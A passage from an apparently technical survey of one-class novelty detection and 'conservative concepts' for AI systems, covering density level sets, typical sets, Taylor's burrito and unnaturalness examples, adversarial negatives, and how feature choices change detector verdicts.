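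The estimates hold for all patterns at once, so the guarantee also covers items a system has deliberately searched for. A poisoned burrito is rejected if "contains botulinum" is one of the patterns. If the danger lies in a combination of ingredients that nobody listed as a pattern, the burrito may be accepted. The guarantee also does not limit the total rate of false rejection. If each of 50 independent measurements has one range that contains 1% of the members, about 39% of the members fit at least one rare pattern.

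### An adversary who chooses the negatives

El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, treat the problem as a game. The learner knows the distribution P of members exactly and chooses a rule that rejects at most a share δ of them. An adversary who knows the rule then chooses the distribution Q of non-members. If the rule is deterministic, the adversary can send only an item that the rule accepts, so the false acceptance rate is 100%. The learner's best strategy is to reject each item with probability δ, regardless of what it is. With δ = 5%, the false acceptance rate is then 95%.

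This game suits password checks and fraud detection better than judging burritos, because an intruder can behave exactly like a legitimate user, while a burrito identical to a good one is also good. If the adversary may send only real non-members and the hypothesis class contains the true concept, the closure rejects everything the adversary can send.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson make the game easier for the learner by requiring Q to differ from P. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(Q/P) over items drawn from Q. With the reverse divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over items drawn from P, the adversary could make the difference as large as required by almost never sending one kind of item, and could choose the rest of Q freely.

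Suppose that 90% of genuine screwdrivers have plain handles and 10% have striped ones, and that the learner may reject 10% of them. It rejects the striped ones. An unconstrained adversary sends only plain-handled fakes, and the learner accepts them all. If the distribution of fakes must diverge from the genuine one by at least one bit, the adversary has to send about 58% striped fakes, and the false acceptance rate falls to 42%. In general, a linear program gives the best rule, which may be random. In simulations with 50 kinds of items, random rules did clearly better than deterministic ones until the required divergence became large, but neither kind did well when the required divergence was small.

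They also examine when it is best to reject the rarest items, as level sets do. Among deterministic rules, this is the best defence if the adversary is free to send rare items as well as common ones, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose that three kinds of items make up 6%, 9% and 85% of the members, and that the learner may reject at most 10% of members. It can then reject either the first kind or the second. If the adversary sends the three kinds in proportions of 1%, 2% and 97%, rejecting the second kind catches twice as many fakes as rejecting the first, which is the rarest. An intruder who has watched legitimate users would tend to copy their common behaviour and so attack in this way.

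## High-density regions and typical sets as definitions of normal

Most of the detectors described so far accept an item if the density of positive examples around it is high enough. They therefore always accept items in the densest regions, even when hardly any members of the class resemble those items.

Suppose a burrito contains 100 beans in fixed positions, and each bean is independently whole with probability 75% and split otherwise. The most probable arrangement is 100 whole beans. Any particular arrangement of 75 whole beans and 25 split ones is about 850 billion times less probable, but there are about 2.4 × 10²³ such arrangements. Exactly 75 beans are therefore whole in 9% of burritos, while all 100 are whole in about three burritos in ten trillion.

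### The typical set of a Gaussian

Information theorists call the items that do turn up typical. They measure how surprising an item x is by −log p(x), and the average surprise over the whole distribution is its entropy H. For a single item, the typical set consists of every x with

$$\big|-\log p(x)-H\big|\le\varepsilon$$

where ε is a tolerance. The original definition concerns long sequences of independent draws, and uses the average surprise per draw. A theorem guarantees that the typical set contains nearly all the probability if the sequence is long enough. As Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, point out, one item with many independent measurements is itself a long sequence.

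In a standard Gaussian with d measurements, the surprise is a constant plus ‖x‖²/2, and the entropy is the same constant plus d/2. The typical set is therefore a shell around the origin, where ‖x‖² is within 2ε of d. With 1,000 measurements, ‖x‖² is a sum of 1,000 squared normal numbers, with mean 1,000 and standard deviation about 45. Nearly all samples lie about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin, 95% of them between 30.2 and 33.0. The density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times as high as at a distance of 31.6, but the region near the origin has so little volume that samples practically never land there.

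The smallest region with 95% coverage is still a ball around the origin, because level sets are minimum-volume sets. Its radius is about 32.8. The shell from 30.2 to 33.0 has the same coverage but about 400 times the volume, because it extends slightly further out to compensate for the core it omits. The typical set is therefore not tight by volume, although in 1,000 dimensions a factor of 400 corresponds to only a 0.6% difference in radius.

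Removing everything within 25 of the origin from the ball lowers the coverage by about 10⁻²² and the volume by less than one part in 10¹¹⁷, so neither measure gives a practical reason to exclude this core. But a system that searches the accepted region for its densest point will end up in the core.

### Small, cold and crystalline

Jessica Taylor, first author of the 2016 agenda that proposed research on conservative concepts, described a physical version of this problem in the post *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. A system studies files that specify the position of every atom in some real burritos, learns a probability distribution over such files, and must then make burritos with a nanofactory. A commenter suggested making burritos with low information content relative to good recipes, which amounts to choosing the most probable ones. Taylor replied that under almost any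 distribution, the most probable burritos would be small, cold and crystalline.

Most of the information in a burrito file describes the random positions of warm atoms. A burrito takes fewer bits to describe if it has fewer atoms, if they hardly move, or if they form a regular lattice. These reductions are much larger than the number of bits that distinguish good food from bad. A frozen crystal would therefore easily pass a density threshold, even though nobody has ever made a burrito like that.

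Something similar happens in image generators. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, towards images of high density. When steered, a model of small photographs produced blurry images with higher densities than all 512 ordinary samples at each noise level they tried. Larger models produced cartoons, although their training data contained none. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density. Across 1,344 such images, density had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by its compressed file size. Six sevenths of these images had been blurred, which probably raised the correlation.

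It isn't obvious that a conservative concept should always exclude the densest items. Taylor and colleagues wanted a fairly average screwdriver. If 1,000 measurements of a screwdriver's surface vary like a Gaussian, the densest point is a screwdriver exactly average in all of them. It would be smoother than any real one and would probably work very well. But density alone can't distinguish this harmless case from the frozen burrito, and excluding the densest region in both cases would reject almost no ordinary members.

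### Capping unnaturalness

Taylor proposed sampling a burrito from the learned distribution b instead of searching for the best one. If b is accurate, the result should be much like a burrito made in the usual way. But the factory may be unable to print most burritos. Sampling only from the printable ones could be dangerous, because if all of those contained harmful nanobots, the factory would be certain to print a harmful burrito.

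Let f be the distribution from which the system actually samples. Taylor measures its bits of unnaturalness by the largest factor by which f makes any burrito more likely than b does:

$$u=\max_x\ \log_2\frac{f(x)}{b(x)}$$

If f is b restricted to the burritos the factory can print, this factor is one divided by the total probability of those burritos under b. A factory that can print one in eight natural burritos has 3 bits of unnaturalness, and a factory that can print only one in a billion has about 30 bits.

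A low value limits the expected cost. Let c(x) be the harm that burrito x does, which must not be negative. Since f(x) is at most 2ᵘ b(x) for every burrito,

$$\mathbb E_f[c]=\sum_x f(x)\,c(x)\ \le\ 2^u\sum_x b(x)\,c(x)=2^u\,\mathbb E_b[c]$$

With 3 bits, the expected harm is therefore at most 8 times the natural level. If one in a million natural burritos is poisonous, at most eight in a million of the system's burritos will be. The bound holds for every kind of harm at once, including poisons that nobody has thought of.

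The cap also limits how often a system can produce outputs in the Gaussian's core. A system whose outputs all lie within 25 of the origin has at least 73 bits of unnaturalness, because natural samples land there with a probability of only about 10⁻²². A system with a cap of 3 bits would land there at most 8 times as often as natural samples do. The cap needs no density threshold, because it limits how often the system makes something relative to how often that thing occurs naturally.

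However, the cap may leave the system unable to act. Every new way of making burritos produces some that were unlikely before, and most of these are harmless. Suppose natural burritos vary in 20 independent details, such as the direction of the fold, each equally likely to go either way. A machine that always makes the same 20 choices has 20 bits of unnaturalness, and the bound then allows costs up to about a million times the natural level. Taylor saw no clear way to decide which departures are safe.

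Repeated sampling is a more serious problem. The bits add up over independent draws, so a batch of 100 burritos at 3 bits each has 300 bits. If each burrito does its harm separately, the expected total harm is still at most 8 times that of 100 natural burritos. But if the harm depends on the batch as a whole, the bound is a factor of 2³⁰⁰, which is useless. In Taylor's example, a large number of burritos would reveal most of f, which could contain a dangerous message. One possible fix is to also limit how unnatural the process that chooses f can be.

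The bound also depends on the condition that costs can't be negative. A single burrito might change the course of history, for better in half of all cases and for worse in the other half, so that the effects cancel on average. One bit of unnaturalness is enough to exclude the good half. And the bound is relative to b, which the system has to learn from a limited number of burritos. If b makes a poisonous burrito far too likely, a low number of bits doesn't protect against it.

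### Testing for typicality

Researchers found a related problem with deep generative models in the late 2010s. These neural networks learn a distribution from examples and can produce new items from it, and many can also estimate an item's density. Nalisnick and colleagues warned in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that comparing densities alone cannot identify the training set or items like it. In their best-known example, a model called Glow, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 collection, gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection than to its own training data. Yet the images Glow generated never looked like house numbers.

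Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that the house numbers resembled the Gaussian's core, with high density but outside the typical set. They proposed to reject a batch of M items if

$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M -\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|>\varepsilon$$

where Ĥ is the average surprise of the training examples. To set ε, they repeatedly drew batches from held-out members and noted how far the average usually strayed from Ĥ. The test rejects items whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low.

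With the model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two images of house numbers, every batch of ten, and about 1% of batches of new CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger batches help because chance variation in the average shrinks like 1/√M, where M is the batch size. But they can't help if members and non-members have almost the same average surprise. For one model trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only about 1% of batches of 25 images of letters. For Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average surprise of CIFAR-10 photographs was even closer to the target than that of new faces, so no threshold could reliably separate them.

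### Does the fault lie with density or with the model?

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) doubted that typical sets explain why these models fail to detect out-of-distribution images. They argued that real house numbers probably have zero density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, since nobody would expect to draw one from it, however many samples they took. A perfect model would then reject every house number. If house numbers did have positive density there, even the best possible detector would sometimes make mistakes.

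They also showed how small the model's error could be. Suppose a million items are equally common members, and 10,000 other items are non-members with a true probability of zero. If a model moves 1% of the total probability from the members to the non-members and spreads it evenly, each non-member has a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly more than each member's 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The average surprise of members rises by only 0.01, from 13.8155 to 13.8255. Samples from the model are still members 99% of the time, but a density threshold that accepts any member also accepts every non-member. With only 100 non-members, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to cause the same failure.

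On this view, the typicality test can work because it corrects for a known error in the model. If the model assigns too much density to non-members, unusually high density is a warning sign, whatever the true distribution looks like.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In the bean example, replacing one particular arrangement of 75 whole and 25 split beans in the typical set with the burrito of 100 whole beans gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher probability. High coverage and small size therefore can't justify rejecting the all-whole burrito. This objection is sound, but coverage and size can't justify accepting that burrito either, because a set that excludes it has practically the same coverage and size. The decision has to depend on what the user wants from the concept.

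Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offered another explanation. If non-members follow a distribution Q and a model has density p, the average log-density of non-members is

$$\mathbb E_Q[\log p]=-D(Q\,\|\,p)-H(Q)$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the model and H(Q) is the entropy of the non-members. Simple images have low entropy, which raises their average density. The formula allows even a perfect model to prefer non-members. For example, let members follow the 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, and let non-members follow a Gaussian with half the standard deviation. The average of ‖x‖² is then 1,000 for members and 250 for non-members, so the non-members' log-density is higher by 375 on average.

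Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that model error may still contribute. If photographs and house numbers never overlap, D is infinite for a perfect model, and the average log-density of house numbers should be minus infinity, but real models assign them finite and often high densities.

The Gaussian examples prove that density can fail even when the model has no error, and Zhang and colleagues' example proves that a tiny error is enough to make it fail. Which explanation applies to the house numbers depends on whether the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs gives them any density. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about this can't be tested.

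### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The typical set is still a common starting point. *SCOPED* (2025) bases a detector for single items on it, and *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a comparison of detectors for brain recordings, includes the typicality test as a baseline. But the evidence that the test works well on single items is weak. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) compared it with plain density and with the paper's own test on three image collections, including CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The table gives the AUC for each pair.

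| Members | Non-members | Low density | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Typicality detects non-members better than plain density only when the non-members are images of house numbers, the case that inspired it. When the members are CIFAR-10 photographs, typicality ranks ordinary members with plain backgrounds as the strangest images, because their density is unusually high.

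Bomatter and colleagues' noise test uses a model that learns a reversible path from Gaussian noise to images. Running the model backwards should turn a member of the class into thousands of independent Gaussian values. The test checks whether the values have the expected distribution and whether they are correlated with each other. It doesn't use the density. Its main failure is also with plain backgrounds, which leave visible patches in the noise even for members.

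Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, found support for the entropy explanation. They added faint random noise to images of house numbers, which raises their entropy, and the AUC of plain density rose from a very low value to nearly 1. This result doesn't rule out model error, because a faulty model might also give too much density to smooth images and very little to noisy ones.

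The problem may be uncommon outside images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested plain density on 47 data tables, most with fewer than 100 measurements per item. Plain density had the highest average AUC of 14 methods, at 0.86. They chose each method's settings by its average AUC on the same tables, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. They attribute the difference from images to the tables' fewer measurements and the weaker correlations between them. For a concept with a few dozen measurements, plain density may be good enough at recognising anomalies that occur in practice, but these results provide little evidence about a system that deliberately looks for the densest item.

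### What a test on one item can tell

A test on a single item reduces the item to a score and compares that score with the scores of known members. The test can show that the score is rare among members, and conformal calibration can keep the false rejection rate at a chosen level.

An item can have an ordinary score without being a member. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every such test has some distribution of non-members against which it does no better than chance, even if the tester knows the distribution of members exactly. For the Gaussian, moving each sample to the first axis without changing its distance from the origin produces such a distribution. Each new item has one measurement of about 31.6 and 999 measurements of exactly zero. No real sample looks like this, but the item has the same density and typicality as the sample it came from. A system searching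 the typical shell can find such an item as easily as it can find the origin in a density level set.

Bomatter and colleagues' test would catch this item, because 999 zeros don't look like draws from a bell curve. But it also checks only certain properties, and other abnormal items can have those properties and pass. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about the origin, which looks normal or abnormal depending on the property tested. Its distance from the centre is highly unusual, but the average of its 1,000 measurements is zero, which is normal.

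Some faults also show up only when items are compared. If a factory makes a hundred screwdrivers that are identical down to the last scratch, each may pass every test on its own. Testing items as a batch can also miss faults that testing them individually would catch. In the Gaussian example, an item at the origin has a squared distance of 0, and one far outside the shell may have a squared distance of 2,000. Their average is 1,000, so the typicality test accepts the pair, although it would reject either item alone.

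## How features, distances and reference measures change the verdict

Density thresholds and typicality tests both depend on the features used to describe the items. If square tiles have sides spread evenly between 1 and 10 cm, every side length has the same density, 1/9 per centimetre, so no tile counts as rarer than any other. The smallest tiles have the lowest density if a program records the logarithm of the side instead, and the largest tiles do if it records the area.

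### Stretching and squeezing a scale

Suppose a program replaces each measurement x by y = f(x), where f is smooth and no two values of x give the same y. The density of the new measurement is

$$p_Y(y)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

The slope f′(x) is the factor by which f stretches the scale around x. Stretching spreads the items out and lowers their density, and squeezing raises it. With several measurements, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope and gives the factor by which f enlarges a small volume around x.

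For the base-10 logarithm, the slope is 1/(x ln 10), so the density is about 0.26x. It rises from 0.26 for the smallest tiles to 2.6 for the largest, so the smallest region with 90% coverage on the log scale leaves out sides below 1.9 cm. For the area, the slope is 2x and the density is 1/(18x), which falls as x increases, so the smallest region with 90% coverage on the area scale leaves out sides above 9.1 cm.

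A change of units has the same slope everywhere, so it scales every density by the same factor and preserves their order. Only nonlinear changes to the features can reorder the items by density.

*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) warned particle physicists that changing coordinates can change which events have low density. This matters because many searches for unknown particles look for low-density collisions. In the paper's simplest example, ordinary events follow a standard Gaussian and interesting events follow the same Gaussian shifted up by 1. Low density picks out both tails, and it achieves an AUC of about 0.64 because interesting events are more common in the upper tail. Replacing every value by its percentile among ordinary events gives ordinary events a flat density, and the AUC falls to 0.5. Replacing x by tanh(x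 + 2) instead squeezes the high values together, so ordinary events are densest around the original x = 2. Interesting events are more than four times as common as ordinary ones there, and the AUC falls to about 0.25.

They also trained two neural networks on a two-dimensional version. One estimated the density, and the other, an autoencoder, learned to compress ordinary events and flagged any event it reconstructed badly. Both did reasonably well at first, failed after the change to percentiles, and systematically discarded the interesting events after the tanh change. On simulated collisions with realistic measurements, the effect was smaller but noticeable.

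### What a perfect density leaves open

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, asked whether such failures would go away if a program knew the density exactly. Their starting principle is that, with unlimited data, a detector should reach the same verdict on an object from either of two descriptions if a continuous and invertible function converts one into the other. For example, recording the logarithm of a tile's side length instead of the length itself shouldn't change whether the tile counts as an anomaly. Ordinary classification meets this standard, since we can translate a perfect rule for one description into a perfect rule for the other, but density thresholds and typicality tests don't.

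Their argument has three steps, each using a more damaging change in how items are described. First, one can make almost any distribution uniform by replacing each item's first measurement with its percentile, the second with its percentile among items that share the first, and so on. Every item then has density 1, so a density threshold accepts everything or nothing, and a typicality test accepts everything.

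Second, one can give the items any densities one likes. Choose a continuous score s(x) that is always above some positive number, and replace x by

$$z=\int_0^x \frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

The slope of this function is p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by this slope gives the new density, s(x). If s is high where p is low, the function reverses the ranking. With several measurements, changing one of them in this way is enough.

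The third step addresses the objection that one could require a standard form, such as a Gaussian in every measurement. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, with two or more measurements, one can swap the densities of a normal item and a strange one without changing the overall distribution. They flatten the distribution and draw a disc around the midpoint of the two items, stretching the space first if the disc would not fit. They then rotate the disc, by half a turn at the two items' distance from the centre and by less and less towards the edge. This swaps the items but leaves the distribution flat, because rotation doesn't change areas. Undoing the flattening restores the original distribution.

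Nobody would describe screwdrivers like this on purpose, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely tamper with features to mislead a detector. But they point out that cameras, image processing and resizing all transform data for other reasons. They also give an example that needs no odd transformation, only the ordinary red, green and blue values of pixels. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, with each value inside an interval of length 1. Nearly all the others are black or almost black, with each value between 0 and 10. White pixels are 1,000 times as rare but occupy a thousandth of the volume, so the two groups have the same density. One pixel in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, with a tenth of that density. A density threshold therefore rejects the grey pixels, which hardly anyone would notice, and accepts the white ones, which stand out.

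The argument assumes that the density is above zero everywhere. A density of exactly zero stays zero under every smooth change of description with a smooth inverse, so if house numbers never occur among CIFAR-10 photographs, as Zhang and colleagues supposed, a perfect model rejects them in any description. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images would make the two distributions overlap. That's correct, but the noise gives house numbers only a tiny density, and whether that density is low compared with that of real photographs again depends on the description.

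Items stored on a computer have probabilities instead of densities, and relabelling the items doesn't change their probabilities. But which outcome is most probable still depends on which items we choose to count as the same. In the bean example, the most probable arrangement is 100 whole beans. If we record only how many beans are whole, the most probable count is 75, and a count of 100 is very unlikely.

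### A stated reference measure

A comparison between two densities survives any change of description. Let q be the density of the reference measure. The change from x to y divides both p and q by the same slope, so

$$\frac{p_Y(y)}{q_Y(y)}=\frac{p_X(x)}{q_X(x)}$$

A reference measure spread evenly over side length gives every tile a ratio of 1. One spread evenly over the logarithm of side length gives a tile of side x a ratio of about 0.26x, so the smallest tiles are the rarest, and this stays true if the program stores areas instead. Which tiles are strange therefore has a definite answer only relative to a specified reference distribution.

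The idea dates back to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), in which Bishop proposed density thresholds for neural networks and tested them on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh note that the method can be read as comparing members with novel items that are spread uniformly. On this reading, the reference measure is a prior over non-members. Steinwart and colleagues showed that the resulting level set is the best classifier if this prior is right.

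Users can then argue about the prior. Le Lan and Dinh list several alternatives to a uniform prior, including the members' own distribution blurred with noise, the distribution implied by a file compressor, and the distribution of a broader collection that contains the members. They acknowledge that each is a guess about what anomalies are like.

Data can sometimes replace the guess. Kasieczka and colleagues trained a third detector to separate ordinary events from a mixture in which 10% of the events were anomalous. Such a classifier learns a ratio of densities, and it performed equally well in all three descriptions. But it needed a sample that contained anomalies, which a purely one-class problem doesn't provide.

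The choice of features and reference measure matters a great deal for a concept like "burrito". If the features are the positions of atoms and the reference measure spreads those positions evenly, nearly all of its weight falls on shapeless clouds of gas. A region containing every burrito and every brick would have practically no volume under this measure. It would still be far larger than the region containing only burritos, but the measure would be a poor guide to the objects a factory might plausibly make. A more useful reference measure would concentrate on things a system could build and might try to build, which are hard to list in advance.

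### Which methods keep their verdicts

Most detectors use distances, random cuts or a class of hypotheses instead of computing a true density, and each reacts differently when the features change. The table covers the case where someone transforms the training data and the new items in the same way, then retrains the detector with the same settings. A nonlinear monotone change, such as taking logarithms, keeps the values in order but changes the spacing between them.

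| Method | Rescale one feature | Rotate the features | Nonlinear monotone change of one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| True density level set with fixed coverage | Keeps | Keeps | Can change |
| Density ratio, with the reference measure transformed too | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Gaussian kernel density | Can change | Keeps | Can change |
| Nearest neighbours | Can change | Keeps | Can change |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM and SVDD | Can change | Keeps | Can change |
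| Mahalanobis distance | Keeps | Keeps | Can change |
| Isolation forest | Keeps, apart from chance | Can change | Can change |
| Closure with boxes | Keeps | Can change | Keeps |

Kernel density, nearest neighbours and Gaussian-kernel support vector machines all depend on ordinary distance, which changes when one feature is rescaled but not when the data are rotated. Suppose one new screwdriver differs from the nearest example only in being 1 cm longer, and another only in having a shaft 3 mm thicker. If the program records both measurements in centimetres, the distances are 1 and 0.3, so the longer one is stranger. If it records length in centimetres and thickness in millimetres, the distances are 1 and 3, so the thicker one is stranger.

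Taking logarithms can also reverse a verdict. The six example screwdrivers range from 10 to 21 cm, so a 9 cm screwdriver is 1 cm from its nearest example and a 22.5 cm screwdriver is 1.5 cm from its nearest example. On a natural logarithmic scale, these distances are 0.105 and 0.069, so the 9 cm screwdriver is now farther from the examples.

Many programs divide each feature by its standard deviation before they compute distances. This removes the dependence on units but makes the verdict depend on rotation, because rotating the data mixes the features and changes their standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance avoids both problems. It measures how far an item lies from the average member after correcting for the members' spread and for correlations between features. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, note that invertible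 linear changes to the features don't affect this distance if the program knows the true average and spread. Practical versions add a small constant to keep the calculation stable, so the invariance is only approximate.

An isolation forest repeatedly picks a feature at random, cuts its range at a random point, and treats an item as strange if it takes only a few cuts to separate it from the rest. Changing the units doesn't affect where the cuts fall among the examples, but changing the examples' relative spacing does. The first cut through the six screwdrivers falls in the gap between 13 and 20 cm with a probability of 64%, or 58% if the program uses logarithms. Rotation also matters, because each cut uses only one feature.

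The smallest box around the examples depends only on which examples have the lowest and highest values of each feature, so monotone changes to individual features don't affect which objects it accepts, but rotating the axes does. Suppose the handles and shafts of real screwdrivers are between 5 and 15 cm long, and the two lengths never differ by more than 1 cm. A box in these features has an area of 100 cm² and accepts a 5 cm handle on a 15 cm shaft. If the features are instead the sum and difference of the two lengths, the box rejects this object and has a fifth of the area, measured in the original lengths.

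A detector with more "keeps" entries in its row isn't necessarily better. The box doesn't use spacing, so changes in spacing don't affect it, but it also can never exclude the gap between short and long screwdrivers. A user who has chosen a scale on which equal steps matter equally may want the verdict to depend on that scale.

### Omitted features

All the changes so far were invertible, so each description contained the same information. Leaving information out is more dangerous. Two burritos can look identical in photographs even if one contains botulinum toxin. Any detector that uses only photographs must give both the same score, whether it uses a density, a distance, a closure or a ratio, and more photographs won't help.

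A detector that judges burritos from photographs may accept only a narrow range of photographs, but it puts no limit on botulinum in the burritos themselves, because photographs don't show it. A system optimising for something else could therefore raise the toxin to any level, which is Stuart Russell's point about variables that an objective leaves out. So a conservative concept has to be about burritos rather than pictures of them.

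One response is to measure everything, down to the position of every atom. That exposes the concept to the opposite mistake.

### The radioactive burrito

In a reply to Taylor's burrito proposal, a critic supposed that a distant gamma-ray burst had raised the level of carbon-14 throughout the food chain. Every example burrito came from this period, so the system learned that burritos have a high level of carbon-14. The excess had faded by the time the system had to make its own, so none of the ordinary burritos it could make matched the learned distribution, and all of them were infinitely unnatural by Taylor's measure.

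Every example happened to be radioactive, though nobody intended radioactivity to be part of the concept. The smallest box around the examples would also require it, because the box sets a lower limit for carbon-14 just as it sets an upper limit for botulinum.

The example gets worse when the system tries to satisfy the requirement. Suppose bits of tin foil sometimes got into the original burritos, so the learned distribution allows some variation in metal. The system could then fill a burrito with tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon to raise the proportion of carbon-14. Under the learned distribution, these burritos are unlikely but possible, while clean burritos with ordinary carbon are impossible. The rule would therefore favour the burritos with machines, even though it was meant to prevent strange engineering.

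Positive examples alone can't separate an incidental feature from an essential one. Suppose every example is a food that contains no botulinum toxin and a lot of carbon-14. A learner that requires both features will reject safe food that is low in carbon-14, while one that requires neither may accept food that poisons someone. To tell the features apart, we need outside knowledge or examples from other periods and places, in which carbon-14 levels vary but the toxin is still absent.

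An incidental requirement is also easier to find than an omitted feature. It causes false rejections, so somebody who tests the detector on fresh burritos will notice that it rejects them all. An omitted feature causes false acceptances, which nobody can find by testing the detector on good burritos.

### One detector on different pictures of the same objects

Several experiments change the features but keep the same detector. Most use CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The researchers treat one class as normal, train on its images, test against the other nine, and average the AUC over all ten choices of normal class.

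In *Fast Distance-based Anomaly Detection in Images Using an Inception-like Autoencoder* (2020), a nearest-neighbour detector had an AUC of 0.60 on raw pixels, 0.61 on features from a basic autoencoder and 0.70 on features from a more elaborate one. In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, 2020), the features came from a network already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the score was the average squared distance to the nearest training images. This detector had an AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.62 for a one-class support vector machine in earlier work. The nearest-neighbour rules in the two papers differ slightly, but that probably explains little of the gap between 0.60 and 0.925.

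Part of the gain comes from prior knowledge. The network learned from ImageNet's labels to separate different kinds of objects and to ignore much of the variation in lighting and position, and the CIFAR-10 benchmark also tests how well a method separates kinds of objects. The features also worked on images unlike ImageNet's, though less well on some. The AUC was 0.92 for objects in aerial photographs and 0.83 for white blood cells under a microscope.

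Useful features for novelty detection can be learned without labels. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*, compared two networks trained on unlabelled images. DINO had learned to give similar features to different views of the same picture, and a masked autoencoder had learned to fill in hidden patches. With the same nearest-neighbour rule on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.97 for DINO and 0.78 for the masked autoencoder. With the masked autoencoder's features, an image's nearest neighbours tended to have similar colours, whatever they showed. Yet masked autoencoders had set records on tasks where researchers can retrain the network with labels, so the best features for those tasks need not be the best for measuring distance.

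On data tables, by contrast, nearest neighbours on the original columns had an average AUC of 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.88 and 0.89 on two kinds of learned features. In 2026, Yi and colleagues passed each row through an untrained neural network with random weights. The Mahalanobis distance in these features had an average AUC of 0.86 on 47 tables, the highest of the methods they compared. People have usually chosen the columns of a table because they matter, which is not true of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

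### When richer features make detection worse

Reiss and colleagues describe two companies that want to detect anomalies in pictures of cars. One looks for new models and the other for unusual driving. Each company's anomalies are false alarms for the other, so no single set of features suits both, and one can't tell from unlabelled images which kind of anomaly to detect.

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue in *No Free Lunch* that richer features can make anomaly detection worse. They first tested a nearest-neighbour detector on medical records, with healthy patients as members and diabetic patients as anomalies. They added eight measurements one at a time, starting with the most relevant. The AUC rose up to the fourth measurement and fell with each one after that.

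They also proved a theorem for members that follow a standard Gaussian in d features and anomalies that differ only by a shift in one of them. If a density threshold rejects a fixed share of members, the detection rate falls towards that share as d grows, because chance variation in the other features hides the shift. The gap between the detection rate and the false rejection rate shrinks like 1/√d. For a shift of three standard deviations and a false rejection rate of 5%, the detector catches 85% of anomalies with only the relevant feature, 16% with 100 features, and less than 6% with 10,000.

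Their main experiments used images in which one attribute separated members from anomalies. They compared nearest neighbours with a linear classifier that used the same features but was also trained on labelled anomalies. For facial expressions, nearest neighbours had an AUC of 0.57 and the linear classifier 0.82. For styles of beard, the figures were 0.58 and 0.92. The comparison isn't fair, since a one-class learner has no labelled anomalies, but it shows that the features contained the relevant information and that distance gave it too little weight.

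In a further test, they retrained the network on the members to distinguish labelled values of an attribute, then used nearest neighbours as before. The anomalies had one value of the relevant attribute, and the members had all the others.

| Relevant attribute | AUC with no guidance | Guided by the relevant attribute | Guided by a different attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car model | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
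| Person's identity | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Facial expression | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Correct guidance improved the results in every row, but wrong guidance made them much worse in two rows because the network learned to discard differences that mattered.

*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) turns the theorem into a rule: use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. This is sensible for a company that knows which kind of anomaly it is looking for, but it conflicts with the purpose of a conservative concept, which should exclude even poisons that nobody thought of. When someone drops an attribute to make the detector more sensitive, the detector no longer limits how the system can vary that attribute.

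The conflict arises partly because the detector adds all the features into one distance. In the Gaussian example with 100 features, a detector could instead reject an item if any single feature is extreme, with a stricter limit on each feature so that it still rejects 5% of members overall. This would catch about 35% of the anomalies instead of 16%. Boxes and rare-pattern detectors also check features one at a time, so they are better suited to long lists of features if the harmful difference shows up in a single feature.

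### Texts and the inside of language models

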